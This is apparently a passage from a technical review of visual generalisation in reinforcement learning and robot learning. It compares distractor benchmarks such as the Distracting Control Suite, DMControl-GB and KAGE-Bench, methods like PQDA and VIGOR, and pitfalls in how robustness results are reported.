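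More varied appearance should remove the shortcut if the variation breaks the link between cue and task. The mutual information I(T; Z) measures how much knowing the cue Z reduces uncertainty about the task T. With two equally common tasks and a background that always matches the task, it is 1 bit. If the designer replaces the background at random in half of the demonstrations, cue and task agree 75% of the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits. If the designer replaces it in all of them, the mutual information falls to zero, and the policy has to identify the task from other information.

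Changing the texture of the table or the colour of the mats would leave I(T; Z) at 1 bit, however many textures the designer used. The paper likewise argues that collecting more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. Random textures also wouldn't remove the shortcut created by a camera that is always further left for one of the tasks.

*ReShoot* (2026) tests a more targeted kind of variation, re-rendering recorded demonstrations with new appearances while keeping the recorded actions. In one real-robot test, a policy trained only on the original recordings succeeded with the object named in the instruction in none of 21 trials. A second policy, trained on the re-rendered demonstrations as well, succeeded in nine. In trials with new object colours, the first policy succeeded in none of 40 and the second in 19. Those colours were new only to the first policy, because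 the re-rendered demonstrations included them. The result shows that training on synthetic colours can transfer to real objects, but not that the policy would cope with a colour missing from both sets of demonstrations.

Re-rendering requires the designer to know which cue to vary. *When Listening Becomes Easier* proposes task scrubbing, which requires only a task label for each demonstration. A small classifier is trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features alone, while the part of the policy that produces those features is trained to make this difficult. This makes the instruction a more reliable indicator of the task than the visual features. With viewpoint as the cue, scrubbing raised π₀'s success on swapped pairings from 0% to 48% and reduced its rate of shortcut use from 99% to zero. On the real robot with both cues, it raised success to 92.5% for SmolVLA and 100%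 for SmolVLA-V1. It was less reliable for a newer policy, π₀.₅, which still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time in one of three training runs. All these experiments involved only two tasks at a time.

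## Control tasks with moving backgrounds and look-alike distractors

A robot that works near people will see things moving behind whatever it is handling. Researchers often test whether agents can cope with this using the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks with simulated bodies. The tasks include making a two-legged walker walk, swinging a pole upright on a cart and catching a ball in a cup, with scores from 0 to 1,000. In the original tasks the lighting and background never change, so an agent can treat everything that moves as relevant and still do well.

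*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) keeps the physics of six of these tasks but adds new camera positions, new object colours and background videos. Each can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly during it.

For colours, a difficulty setting β between 0 and 1 limits how far each red, green and blue value can move from its original value x. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws

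x₀ ~ Uniform(x − β, x + β).

In the fixed mode, the colour stays at its starting value, x₀. In the drifting mode, it changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03β, but stays within β of the original colour. If a body's original red value is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the new value lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and drifts by about 0.006 per step. A red body therefore stays fairly red when β is low, and a policy that relies on red might still work.

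The camera has a similar setting. At 0.2, it can swing up to 18 degrees to the side and move up to 30% further away. The number of videos, from 0 to 60, sets the difficulty of the backgrounds. The simulator picks a video and a starting frame at random, then either freezes that frame or plays the video forwards and backwards without cuts.

### Two protocols called distractor tests

Stone and colleagues first trained agents on the ordinary tasks and introduced the changes only in the test. The best agents lost half their score when the camera setting reached 0.2 or the colour setting reached 0.6. Backgrounds did far more damage. Blending in less than 10% of a video frame halved the score, whether or not the background moved.

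The tasks probably explain the tolerance of new colours. In laser tag, an agent can use colour to identify which object to shoot. A walker agent always controls the same body and needs to know its pose, so colour matters mainly for separating the body from the background. The same random colours are therefore a less demanding test in the walker task.

In a second experiment, the agents also trained with the changes. This helped with camera positions and especially with backgrounds, but hardly at all with colours. As the number of training videos grew, the training task became harder and scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 videos kept out of training rose and then levelled off. Training with moving backgrounds worked better than training with frozen ones, possibly because moving backgrounds show the agent a new picture at every step.

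Papers describe both experiments as tests of robustness to distractors, but a good score supports different claims.

| Training | Test | Claim a good score can support |
|---|---|---|
| With distractors | The same distractors | No-cue: the agent can do the task despite them |
| With distractors | New distractors of the same kind | New-values, for that kind |
| Clean images only | Distractors, zero-shot | New-values, for each kind tested |

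Carry-over still needs a test on an axis that training left alone, such as a new camera position after training with varied backgrounds.

Stone and colleagues also combined all three changes at small settings. The best agent on the resulting benchmark, which used the QT-Opt algorithm and trained on randomly cropped images, scored 820 on the ordinary tasks. With camera and colour settings of 0.1 and four videos, it scored 317 in the fixed mode and 343 in the moving mode. With settings of 0.2 and eight videos, it scored 165 in the fixed mode and 103 in the moving mode.

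The combined changes did more harm than expected from their separate effects. In the easier moving version, this agent kept 80% of its score when only the camera changed, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the backgrounds changed. If these effects were independent, it should have kept 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 68% under the combination, but it kept 42%. In the harder moving version, the same calculation gives 39%, and it kept 13%. Testing one change at a time can therefore make an agent look more robust than it would be when several things change at once.

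To find out what the low scores meant, the researchers turned the camera around so that it couldn't see the body. In the harder moving version, the best agents barely beat agents that couldn't see the body, so a score of 103 is very weak evidence that the agent was using what it saw. An agent based on another algorithm, SAC, scored 836 on the ordinary tasks, slightly ahead of the QT-Opt agent, but fell behind it in the easier fixed version, scoring only 182.

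### The DMControl Generalization Benchmark

Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark (2020) uses the clean-training protocol. The agent trains in the unchanged environment and is then tested on new colours or video backgrounds, each at an easy and a hard level. The benchmark adds no other objects to the scene.

*PQDA* (Zhou, Wu and Tan, AAAI 2026) reports some of the best scores so far. The table gives averages over five tasks for the PQDA method and three others. SAC is the basic algorithm on which PQDA builds, and SVEA and SMG are earlier methods designed for robustness.

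| Test | SAC | SVEA | SMG | PQDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, easy | 350 | 736 | 807 | 836 |
| Colours, hard | 314 | 646 | 697 | 821 |
| Video, easy | 267 | 686 | 801 | 831 |
| Video, hard | 116 | 426 | 749 | 754 |

PQDA's average score of 754 on the hard video test hides a clear failure on one task. It scored between 818 and 978 on four of the tasks but only 185 at making a simulated cheetah run, compared with 414 on the easy video test. SMG scored 303 on the same task.

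PQDA separates the moving body from the background in each training image. It randomly changes the body's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and replaces the background with a photograph. It then trains the network to predict similar future reward from the original and altered images.

The other recent method, *VIGOR*, works with agents that plan by using a learned model to predict how their situation will change over several actions. An unfamiliar background can distort the agent's representation of the present, and every predicted step then builds on that error. During training, *VIGOR* shifts all images slightly and blends photographs into half of the starting images. The model is trained to predict the representation that would follow from the images that were only shifted, even when its starting image contains a blended photograph. Training also keeps the representations of a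 frame with and without the photograph close together.

Across six control tasks and seven kinds of visual change, VIGOR averaged 778, the best competitor 752, and the planning agent that VIGOR builds on 599. These figures aren't directly comparable with PQDA's, because the tasks and the changes differ.

On four robot-arm tasks, VIGOR's mean score was 132, 44% higher than the best competitor's 92. But the average of the middle half of the scores, which extreme scores can't distort, was 59 for VIGOR and 51 for the competitor, so much of VIGOR's lead in the mean must come from a minority of high scores.

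### Have the agents rehearsed the test?

PQDA and VIGOR count as trained in a clean environment, but their networks are trained on heavily altered images throughout. PQDA changes the colours and the background, the same two things the benchmark changes. Wang, Lian and Yu (2021) likewise objected in *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* that one agent's training with random colours "to some extent, previews what the test environment would be".

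Some of Zhou and colleagues' own results support the objection. They built a test that changes colours and backgrounds together. On its easiest version, PQDA scored 772 when training altered only the background and 822 when training also altered the body's colours, so training on colour changes helped on a test that included them.

SMG is a more telling comparison because its training blends photographs over the whole image and does not recolour the body separately. On hard videos it nearly matched PQDA, scoring 749 against 754. With hard colours added, SMG fell to 531 and PQDA only to 708. The scores for combined changes may not be fully comparable with those for single changes. On the easy levels, the SAC baseline scored 548 with both changes but only 350 with colours alone and 267 with videos alone, and it is hard to see why adding a second distraction would help.

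PQDA's scores are good evidence that agents can handle new examples of the kinds of change they trained on, because the test videos are not the training photographs. The scores are much weaker evidence that this robustness carries over to other kinds of change, because PQDA's training included both kinds that the benchmark tests.

Training on altered images doesn't guarantee a good score by itself, though. How a method uses those images evidently matters a good deal too. In Wang and colleagues' colour test, which covered nine tasks, the agent trained with random colours averaged 464, while a SAC agent trained without them averaged 467. Their own method, which trains a separate network to remove the background from each image and passes only the foreground to the policy, averaged 793. In *VIGOR*'s experiments, blending photographs into every image, instead of splitting the images into mildly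 and heavily altered ones, gave only 48% of the full method's score on the control tasks.

Testing with changes that don't resemble the training alterations answers the objection better. Wang and colleagues did this with a robot arm that learned to open a drawer on a surface with a simple grid pattern. They trained the network that removes the background with flat colours, noise and random boxes, but no realistic textures, and used test surfaces that came from photographs.

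| Training | Grid | Wood | Metal | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98% | 18% | 35% | 2% |
| With altered images for the policy | 100% | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| With background removal as well | 100% | 18% | 13% | 38% |
| With altered backgrounds for the removal network too | 100% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

All four versions could open the drawer on the grid, so they differed only on the new surfaces. Practice with the boxes and noise enabled the system to handle wood, even though they look nothing like it. On marble, the full system succeeded only 43% of the time.

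*VIGOR* offers two further replies. First, its seven kinds of change include new camera positions, which blending in a photograph doesn't imitate. Second, the method still performed well when the researchers replaced the photographs with quite different alterations, so the result doesn't depend on a chance resemblance between training and test. However, the headline averages cover all seven changes, and the camera scores matter more than those averages for judging whether training rehearsed the test.

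An average can also mislead when it includes the training score, as in Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm results. On a task where the arm puts a peg in a box, PQDA scored 273 in training and between 258 and 270 in five scenes with new colours and textures. An older method, SODA, scored 232 in training and between −104 and 80 in the new scenes. Leaving out the training score lowers PQDA's published average only slightly, from 263 to 261, but lowers SODA's from 64 to 30.

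### Representation distance and the generalisation gap

Both VIGOR and Wang and colleagues' method aim to give the policy nearly the same input whatever the background. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that helps explain why this works. They consider an agent that trains on clean images and then faces distractors. As in DARLA, an encoder φ turns each image s into a representation, from which the policy chooses an action. A distractor changes the image from s to f(s). Suppose it never moves the representation by more than a distance ϱ:

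‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every s.

Suppose also that small changes have limited effects. If the representation moves by a distance d, the action changes by at most L_π · d, and if the action changes by d, the reward changes by at most L_r · d. The distractor can then change the reward at any step by at most L_r · L_π · ϱ. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, so over T + 1 steps the difference in return is at most

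L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

The full theorem adds terms for small differences in physics and starting positions. Because the designer usually can't control these differences, Lyu and colleagues conclude that the most important way to narrow the gap is to reduce ϱ. They report that experiments on the DMControl benchmark agree with the theory.

For an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 100. If L_r · L_π = 1 and ϱ = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10. This is a useful guarantee when rewards are between 0 and 1, because the largest possible discounted return is then about 100. If L_r · L_π is 20 instead, the limit rises to 200. The theorem still holds, but the limit is uninformative because the agent could never lose that much.

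The smoothness assumptions are also restrictive. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when a shot hits its target doesn't satisfy them. Another simplification is that the proof compares rewards along the same sequence of states. In a real episode, a wrong action leads to a different next state, where the agent may make another mistake. If dₜ is the distance between the clean and distracted runs after t steps, the same kind of argument gives

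dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν · dₜ + L_a · L_π · ϱ,

where L_a limits how strongly an action affects the next state and ν limits how quickly existing differences grow. When ν is greater than 1, a small error can grow exponentially. For an episode of fixed length the gap still shrinks to zero with ϱ, so the main conclusion survives, but the guarantee can become much weaker.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a large ϱ need not hurt if the policy ignores the part of the representation that changed. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has ϱ = 0 and no gap, but its agent can't do the task. A good encoder has to ignore the distractor while still distinguishing between different situations.

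An encoder cannot always filter out a look-alike distractor from a single image, because the image may not show which figure the agent controls. Suppose the agent controls a walker on the left while a recording of another walker plays on the right. If the roles were swapped but the picture stayed identical, the encoder would have to give both cases the same representation. If the distractor shifts each case's representation by at most ϱ from that of the same scene without the distractor, the two distractor-free representations can be at most 2ϱ apart. The encoder can therefore keep ϱ small only by making the two situations hard to tell apart. To distinguish them, the agent needs other information, such as which walker responds to its actions.

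### A second robot in the background

In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022) trained agents with 200 background videos and tested them with 50 new ones. About a third of the videos show a moving robot similar to the one the agent controls, and the rest show unrelated scenes.

The main scores combine both kinds of video, so they don't show how much harder the robot videos are. But the researchers also ran an experiment with only look-alikes, where a shifted copy of the agent's own body moves in the background. The table compares those scores with results on unrelated driving videos. InfoPower is Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, and TIA and DBC are two earlier ones.

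| Method | Walker, driving videos | Walker, look-alike | Cheetah, driving videos | Cheetah, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoPower | 972 | 278 | 572 | 207 |
| TIA | 948 | 152 | 579 | 115 |
| DBC | 630 | 104 | 277 | 78 |

Without distractors, InfoPower scored 980 with the walker and 810 with the cheetah. Driving videos barely lowered its walker score, while look-alikes lowered both scores by almost three-quarters. The driving videos were grey, which may have made them easier to ignore, so resemblance may not explain the entire difference. Training time doesn't explain it, because the agents facing look-alikes had trained for longer, one million steps instead of 800,000.

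A car differs from a walker in shape, size and movement, and any of these cues is enough to dismiss it. The recorded walker shares them all. It differs in position, because the copy is shifted, and in not responding to the agent's actions. InfoPower's training objective makes use of the second difference by rewarding representations with a high value of

I(Aₜ₋₁; Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁) = H(Aₜ₋₁ | Zₜ₋₁) − H(Aₜ₋₁ | Zₜ, Zₜ₋₁),

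where Zₜ is the representation at time t, Aₜ₋₁ is the action before it, and H measures uncertainty. The value is high when the agent's actions are varied and the change from one representation to the next reveals which action it took. The pose of the agent's own walker reveals this, but the pose of the recorded one doesn't. InfoPower scored 70% more than the next-best method with the walker and 80% more with the cheetah. It still fell far short of its score without distractors, so the objective helped the agent find the right body but didn't solve the problem.

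Wang and colleagues trained their background-removal network to handle look-alikes by adding darkened copies of the foreground to its training images. In a test with distracting objects, their method scored an average of 806 over five tasks, compared with 583 for SAC. They didn't test the copies separately from the other changes to the images, so we can't tell how much the copies contributed. Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game also includes distractors with the same shape as the agent's character.

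### Following one person among several

In visual tracking, an agent has to distinguish its target from distractors that look like it. In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to steer a camera to follow one simulated person while others walked around. An episode counts as a success only if the agent follows the right person until the end.

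In the first of two training stages, a teacher learned by reinforcement learning to follow the target, using everyone's exact position instead of images, with zero to four distractors present. The distractors were also learning, and each earned more reward when the teacher lost the target and when the distractor itself was near the place in the camera's view where the target should have been. When the researchers removed a penalty for collisions, the distractors learned to surround the camera and block its view, which is a different problem from confusing the teacher.

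In the second stage, which always used two distractors, an agent that saw only images learned to imitate the teacher's actions. Training randomised the lighting and everyone's appearance, and the tests used people whose appearance the agent had never seen. The table gives success rates over 100 episodes in a plain room, with distractors that walked to random places. SARL is an earlier agent that learned from images by reinforcement learning.

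| Tracker | 0 distractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, trained without distractors | 100% | 64% | 46% | 36% | 23% |
| SARL, trained with two random walkers | 100% | 60% | 52% | 38% | 15% |
| Zhong and colleagues' tracker | 100% | 88% | 76% | 65% | 54% |
| Teacher with exact positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the trackers scored perfectly when the target was alone, so a test without distractors would have ranked them equally. Zhong and colleagues' tracker lost about 11 or 12 percentage points with each extra person, including the third and fourth, although its image-based training never included more than two. The teacher's perfect scores show that following the target was always physically possible. The other trackers failed because they had to work from images, in which people look alike and can hide one another.

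Adding two random walkers to SARL's training made little difference. Zhong and colleagues think this is because a random walker seldom crosses in front of the target at a moment when it would confuse the agent.

Their own tracker provides better evidence. They trained another version with scripted walkers instead of distractors that had learned to mislead. Against four scripted walkers, this version succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 54% for the full version. Against only two of the misleading distractors, it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 44% for the full version. The distractors' behaviour is therefore a separate factor, and a test with random movement did not reveal a very large difference between the two trackers.

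In the hardest test of appearance, set in a car park, the target and both distractors looked exactly the same, so the tracker could identify the target only by following it continuously, as in Psychlab's multiple-object tracking task. It succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 25% for the best of the other trackers. In a city scene with four distractors, some of whom might be dressed like the target, it succeeded 51% of the time. It did worse with two identical distractors than with four more varied ones, which fits the idea that resemblance matters more than number, though the two scenes also had different layouts.

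### Look-alikes on a cluttered table

In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) added randomly placed objects to four simulated robot-arm tasks. These objects were similar in shape and colour to the one the robot had to handle.

Their agent multiplies the image features by a soft-edged oval window, so that features near its centre count most. Five numbers set the window's position and shape. To learn where to place the window, the method finds training moments with similar image features but different rewards. It then adjusts the window to make the high-reward moments easier to tell from the low-reward ones. If two scenes look almost the same but the robot succeeds in only one, whatever differs between them probably matters for the task.

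Clutter made this guidance much more important. On an uncluttered task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, an agent with the window but no guidance reached a 50% success rate in slightly fewer steps than an agent without a window. With guidance, it learned 1.87 times as efficiently as the agent without a window. On the cluttered version, the unguided agent failed to learn and did worse than the agent without a window, while the guided agent could learn the task. The window seems to be a disadvantage when it can settle on the wrong block.

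These agents were trained and tested on the same cluttered tasks, so a good score supports only the no-cue claim. Lee and colleagues also didn't run a version with the same number of objects that didn't look like the block, so we can't tell whether the agents struggled because the clutter resembled the block or because there were more objects on the table.

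## KAGE-Bench: changing one visual property at a time

Lee and colleagues' cluttered table had more objects than the clean one, and the objects also looked more like the target. Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench, published in 2026, to separate such changes. It has 34 tests in a simple 2D platform game, each of which changes a single visual property.

The agent moves a character to the right over uneven ground and has to jump where the ground rises. At each step it sees one 128 × 128-pixel colour image and chooses any combination of left, right and jump. By default it earns a reward of 0.2 for each new unit of ground. It loses 10 whenever it jumps, 5 whenever it fails to move sideways and 0.1 at every step. An episode lasts 500 steps. A perfect run covers about 500 units, and the agent succeeds if it covers at least 490.

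Each test pairs a training setting with a test setting. The pairs cover six axes: image filters, lighting effects, the colour of the ground, the background, distractors, and the look of the agent's character. For every pair, the researchers trained ten agents from different random seeds with PPO, a standard algorithm, for 25 million steps each, and ran them under both settings.

### A visual change as a change of policy

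A policy that works from pixels assigns actions to images, while the game's rules are about states, such as where the character stands and where the next rise is. The renderer connects the two. If O_ξ(o | s) is the chance that visual setting ξ draws state s as image o, the induced state policy is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ O_ξ(o | s) · π(a | o).

This is the chance that the agent takes action a in state s, averaged over the images it might see there. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that

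J(π; ξ) = J(π_ξ),

where the right-hand side is the return of a player who sees the state directly and follows π_ξ. Changing the visual setting therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the game as it was and replacing the player.

Suppose that when the character stands in front of a rise, the agent jumps 95% of the time if the background is black and 10% of the time if it is purple. Playing against the purple background then gives the same average results as playing against the black one with an agent that jumps at that point only 10% of the time.

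The proof takes three steps. In a given state, the agent's action depends only on the image, so averaging over images gives π_ξ. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the image can affect what follows only through the action. Any sequence of states and actions therefore has the same probability in both descriptions. This means the theorem holds for anything computed from such a sequence, including the return, the distance covered and the success rate.

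The formula assumes that the renderer draws each image independently, given the state. KAGE-Bench instead picks a background colour at the start of an episode and keeps it, which matters when a test uses several colours. Suppose a level has three rises, and the agent must jump each one at the first attempt. If the game chose black or purple again at every step, the agent would jump with probability 0.525 each time and clear all three rises in 0.525³ = 14% of episodes. Choosing once per episode raises this to ½(0.95³ + 0.10³) = 43%. The theorem still applies to each colour separately, and the tester then averages the two results.

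The theorem also applies only to agents without memory, like the ones in this benchmark. It would have to be extended to whole histories to cover an agent such as UNREAL, whose actions also depend on earlier images.

Under these conditions, the theorem allows a tester to attribute a failure to one axis. Both halves of a pair have the same rules and rewards and differ in only one property of the image, so any drop in performance must come from how the policy responds to that property. But the theorem doesn't establish why the policy responds badly. The agent may have relied on a shortcut, or the change may have removed information that any player would need. For example, one filter multiplies contrast by 128, which pushes almost every colour value to 0 or 255 and may make some of the ground indistinguishable from the background.

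### Losses by axis

Cherepanov and colleagues measure the loss of success relative to success in training:

loss = (S_train − S_test) / S_train.

The table gives averages for each axis. The last column shows how much less ground the agents covered in the test.

| Axis | Pairs | Success in training | Success in test | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
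| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Ground colour | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Dividing by training success matters because some agents never learned the game. Many training scores are close to 90%, 80% or 70%, with standard errors of 10, 13 and 15 points. Those are the errors we would expect if nine, eight or seven of the ten agents always succeeded and the rest never did. An agent that can't play loses nothing when the background changes, so the relative loss mostly describes the agents that learned.

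The ranking depends heavily on the pass mark. A perfect run covers about 500 units and success requires 490, so an agent that pauses for a dozen steps fails. When a filter removed all colour from the image, success fell from 100% to 2%, yet the agents still covered 87% of their usual distance. Backgrounds do the most damage when measured by distance, and filters come third. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the training and test pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent, and they warn against treating the order of the axes as universal. The figure for ground colour comes from a single pair, with cyan ground in training and red in the test.

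That pair is nevertheless the closest to the laser-tag levels, because the agent has to find rises in the ground just as a laser-tag agent has to find bots. The character the agent controls is less like a bot, since the agent doesn't have to pick it out from other things. Recolouring a circular character from teal to pink reduced success by 14.1%, while recolouring the ground reduced it by 62.8%. The harm from recolouring an object can therefore depend on whether the agent needs that object to decide what to do.

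The game also doesn't always require sight. A fixed policy that holds down right and jump throughout the episode succeeds 59% of the time, while random actions never succeed. On five of the six axes, the trained agents' average test success was lower than this blind policy's. Success alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is using the image. The return is more informative, because the blind policy is penalised for every jump and ends with about −5,000, while well-trained agents finish only slightly below zero.

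The researchers also tested each agent every 300 updates, about five times per run, and published the highest value of each measure. If an agent's test success went from 20% to 60% and back to 30%, they would report 60%. They did this to see whether an agent could close the gap at any point in training. Someone who wanted to use the agent couldn't pick that point without first testing on the new looks, so the test scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

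The training and test maxima may also come from different points in training. Their difference would then compare two policies, while the theorem compares one policy under two settings. This is unlikely to matter when success falls from 90% to 1%, but it can matter for small drops.

### One background in training, or several

The background pairs bear most directly on what randomised colours achieve, because they vary the number and kind of looks in training.

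| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Black | 128 images | 90% | 6% | 93.3% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 77% | 78% | −1.3% |

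The second and fourth rows nearly provide the comparison that the laser-tag results lack. Both groups of agents were tested on the same three colours, none of which they had seen in training. Agents trained only on black lost almost all of their performance, while those trained on three other colours lost less than a fifth. This is good evidence for the new-values claim that training on a few colours can prepare an agent for colours it has never seen. However, the test colours were fairly close to the training colours. Purple and indigo are mixtures of red and blue, and lime is close to green, so this is nearer to interpolation than to extrapolation.

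The fifth row suggests that the number of looks seen in training is not all that matters. Agents trained with just one background image lost only 9.6% when it was replaced by another, far less than the agents trained on black. Black may be an unusually poor background to train on. A black pixel is zero in all three colour grids, so it adds nothing to what the network's first layer computes, and the network gets no practice in ignoring a background. A picture, by contrast, contains many colours and edges, which scroll past as the character runs. Training agents on plain purple and testing them on lime would show how much of the loss is due to black in particular, but none of the 34 pairs does this.

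Training on three images instead of one removed the remaining loss but didn't clearly produce better agents. In the table, test success was 85% after training with one image and 78% with three. When the researchers repeated both pairs with a skeleton as the character, it was 89% with one image and 98% with three. Averaged over the two versions, one image gave 87% and three gave 88%. The relative loss disappeared in the first version partly because fewer of the agents trained on three images learned the game at all.

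None of the 34 pairs trains agents on varied backgrounds and then changes something else, such as the lighting. The benchmark's published results can therefore support the new-values claim for backgrounds, but they don't show whether training on many backgrounds helps agents handle changes on other axes. The results also provide no evidence about new rules, because every pair keeps the rules fixed.

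### Mixing the training look into the test

In a further experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on a black background and tested them on mixtures of background colours. One test split the episodes equally between black and white, the next split them equally among black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. Success fell with each added colour.

Some of that fall comes from averaging over colours. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on black and never on any other colour would score 90%/n on an even mixture of n colours that includes black.

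| Colours in the mixture | Score | Score on the new colours alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black only | 90% | – |
| Two | 45% | 0% |
| Three | 30% | 0% |
| Four | 22.5% | 0% |
| Five | 18% | 0% |

The agent fails completely at the first new colour. The scores in the middle column keep falling after that because each added colour reduces the share of black, where the agent succeeds. The 18% score on the five-colour mixture therefore overstates how well the agent generalises, since it can't handle any of the four new colours.

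If the tester also reports success on the training look, we can recover the score on the new ones. With m for the score on a mixture of n looks and s for the score on the single look from training, the average over the others is

(n · m − s) / (n − 1).

An agent that scores 90% on black backgrounds and averages 50% across black and white backgrounds must score 10% on white. Cherepanov and colleagues note that such mixtures combine success on the training background with failure on new ones. Their paired tests with purple, lime and indigo avoid this by leaving out black, the training background.

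The same arithmetic applies whenever an agent trains on part of a large range of appearances and is tested on the whole range. An agent that memorised 60 of 100 textures during training could still score 60% on a test that draws from all 100.

### When more images make the task harder to learn

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) reports a case where more visual variety in training lowered performance even on the training images. Designers therefore should not take the background results to mean that training with as many looks as possible is always best.

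The task is a sliding puzzle with eight tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 grid. Each tile shows a piece of a picture, and the agent has to slide the tiles until the picture is whole. The game picks one picture per episode from a fixed pool, and the rules and rewards are the same for every picture. The table gives success on the training pictures after at most ten million steps. A dash marks a pool size without a published result for that algorithm.

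| Pictures in the pool | PPO | SAC | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | – | 47% | 99% |
| 50 | – | 7% | 87% |
| 100 | – | – | 29% |

These are same-distribution results, so a low score can't be a failure to generalise. With more pictures, the agents ran out of training steps before they had learned the task. PPO needed 1.75 million steps to reach 80% success with one picture and 7.8 million with five, about 4.5 times as many. Learning each picture separately would have taken five times as many, so practice on one picture seems to have helped very little with the next. At that rate, 20 pictures would take more than 30 million steps, three times the limit. SAC and Dreamer needed just under three times as many steps for five pictures as for one, so practice on one picture evidently helped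 them more with the others.

The researchers also froze the PPO and SAC agents' encoders and trained a simple classifier to read the tiles' positions from the encoders' output. For PPO, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% with one picture to 67% with 20. The agents got worse at locating the tiles, even though the puzzle's rules were no harder.

Training on more pictures didn't help PPO and SAC agents with unseen pictures either, and they solved almost none of those puzzles, whatever the size of the pool. An easier test used altered versions of the training pictures, for example with inverted or jittered colours. PPO's success rate on this test was 49% after training with one picture, 53% with five, 34% with ten and 12% with 20. With 20 pictures, its success rate on the original training pictures was also 12%, so the generalisation gap had closed, but only because the agent could hardly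 solve the puzzle at all.

Variety helped against new backgrounds but not here because the agent can ignore the background in the platform game, whereas in the puzzle a tile's correct place depends on what the picture shows. With a familiar picture, the agent can learn that a certain patch belongs in the top left corner. With a new one, it has to work out the whole from the pieces, for instance by matching edges. An agent that fails at this may have learned a sensible method that works only for known pictures, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean it took a shortcut.

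Networks can also handle more than 100 different looks. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) found that more variety kept helping robot policies. With ten visual variations of each state, success from new camera perspectives rose from 27% with 100 training environments to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 environments, increasing the variations per state from five to 20 raised success from 38% to 48%. Variety also helped with lighting and distractors.

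As with Harries and colleagues' random textures, a low score on the puzzle may only mean that the agent never learned the task. Reporting success on both the looks used in training and new ones shows whether this happened.

### Many different characters and a few identical ones

KAGE-Bench's distractor pairs separate variety from resemblance. In all of them, the agents trained without distractors.

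| Agent's character | Distractors added in the test | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Characters with 27 different looks, placed in the level | 0.0% |
| Skeleton | Skeletons, placed in the level | 1.4% |
| Skeleton | Characters with 27 different looks, moving with the camera | 14.4% |
| Skeleton | Skeletons, moving with the camera | 31.4% |
| Teal circle | Indigo circles | 42.4% |
| Teal circle | Seven shapes identical to the agent's | 92.0% |

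Distractor characters with 27 different looks did not reduce performance when they stood in the level and scrolled past with the scenery. Characters with the same 27 looks reduced it by 14.4% when they followed the camera and stayed in view. This suggests that variety of appearance mattered less than where the distractors were and how long they stayed in view. Resemblance also mattered, since skeletons that followed the camera reduced performance about twice as much as a mixture of characters did.

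Adding seven shapes identical to the agent's own reduced success from 75% to 6%. The agents still covered 87% of their usual distance, so they kept running right but seem to have mistimed enough jumps to miss the pass mark. A tester who tried only the first kind of distractor would have wrongly concluded that the agent copes perfectly with other characters, whatever they look like.

Part of this loss may come from giving the agents only one frame at a time. The real character stands on the ground, which is a useful clue, but as with the look-alike walkers, the most reliable difference is that it responds to the agent's actions, which a single frame can't show. The benchmark's software can supply four successive frames instead, and repeating the pair with these would show whether the agents failed to learn the distinction or lacked the information to make it.

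### Changing the training instead of the test

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested methods for making agents more robust on eight of the hardest pairs. One method pastes randomly coloured rectangles over the training images. These agents always succeeded under training conditions, and on seven of the eight pairs they kept more of that success at test than the original agents did. Test success rose from 6% to 34% with seven identical shapes and from 4% to 23% with four added lights. Coloured rectangles don't closely resemble either change, so this is some evidence of modest carry-over.

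With red ground, the method reduced test success from 32% to 4%. The rectangles may have taught the agents to ignore blocks of unexpected colour, including the recoloured ground. Test success was also still very low, at 3%, when every hue was rotated by 180 degrees.

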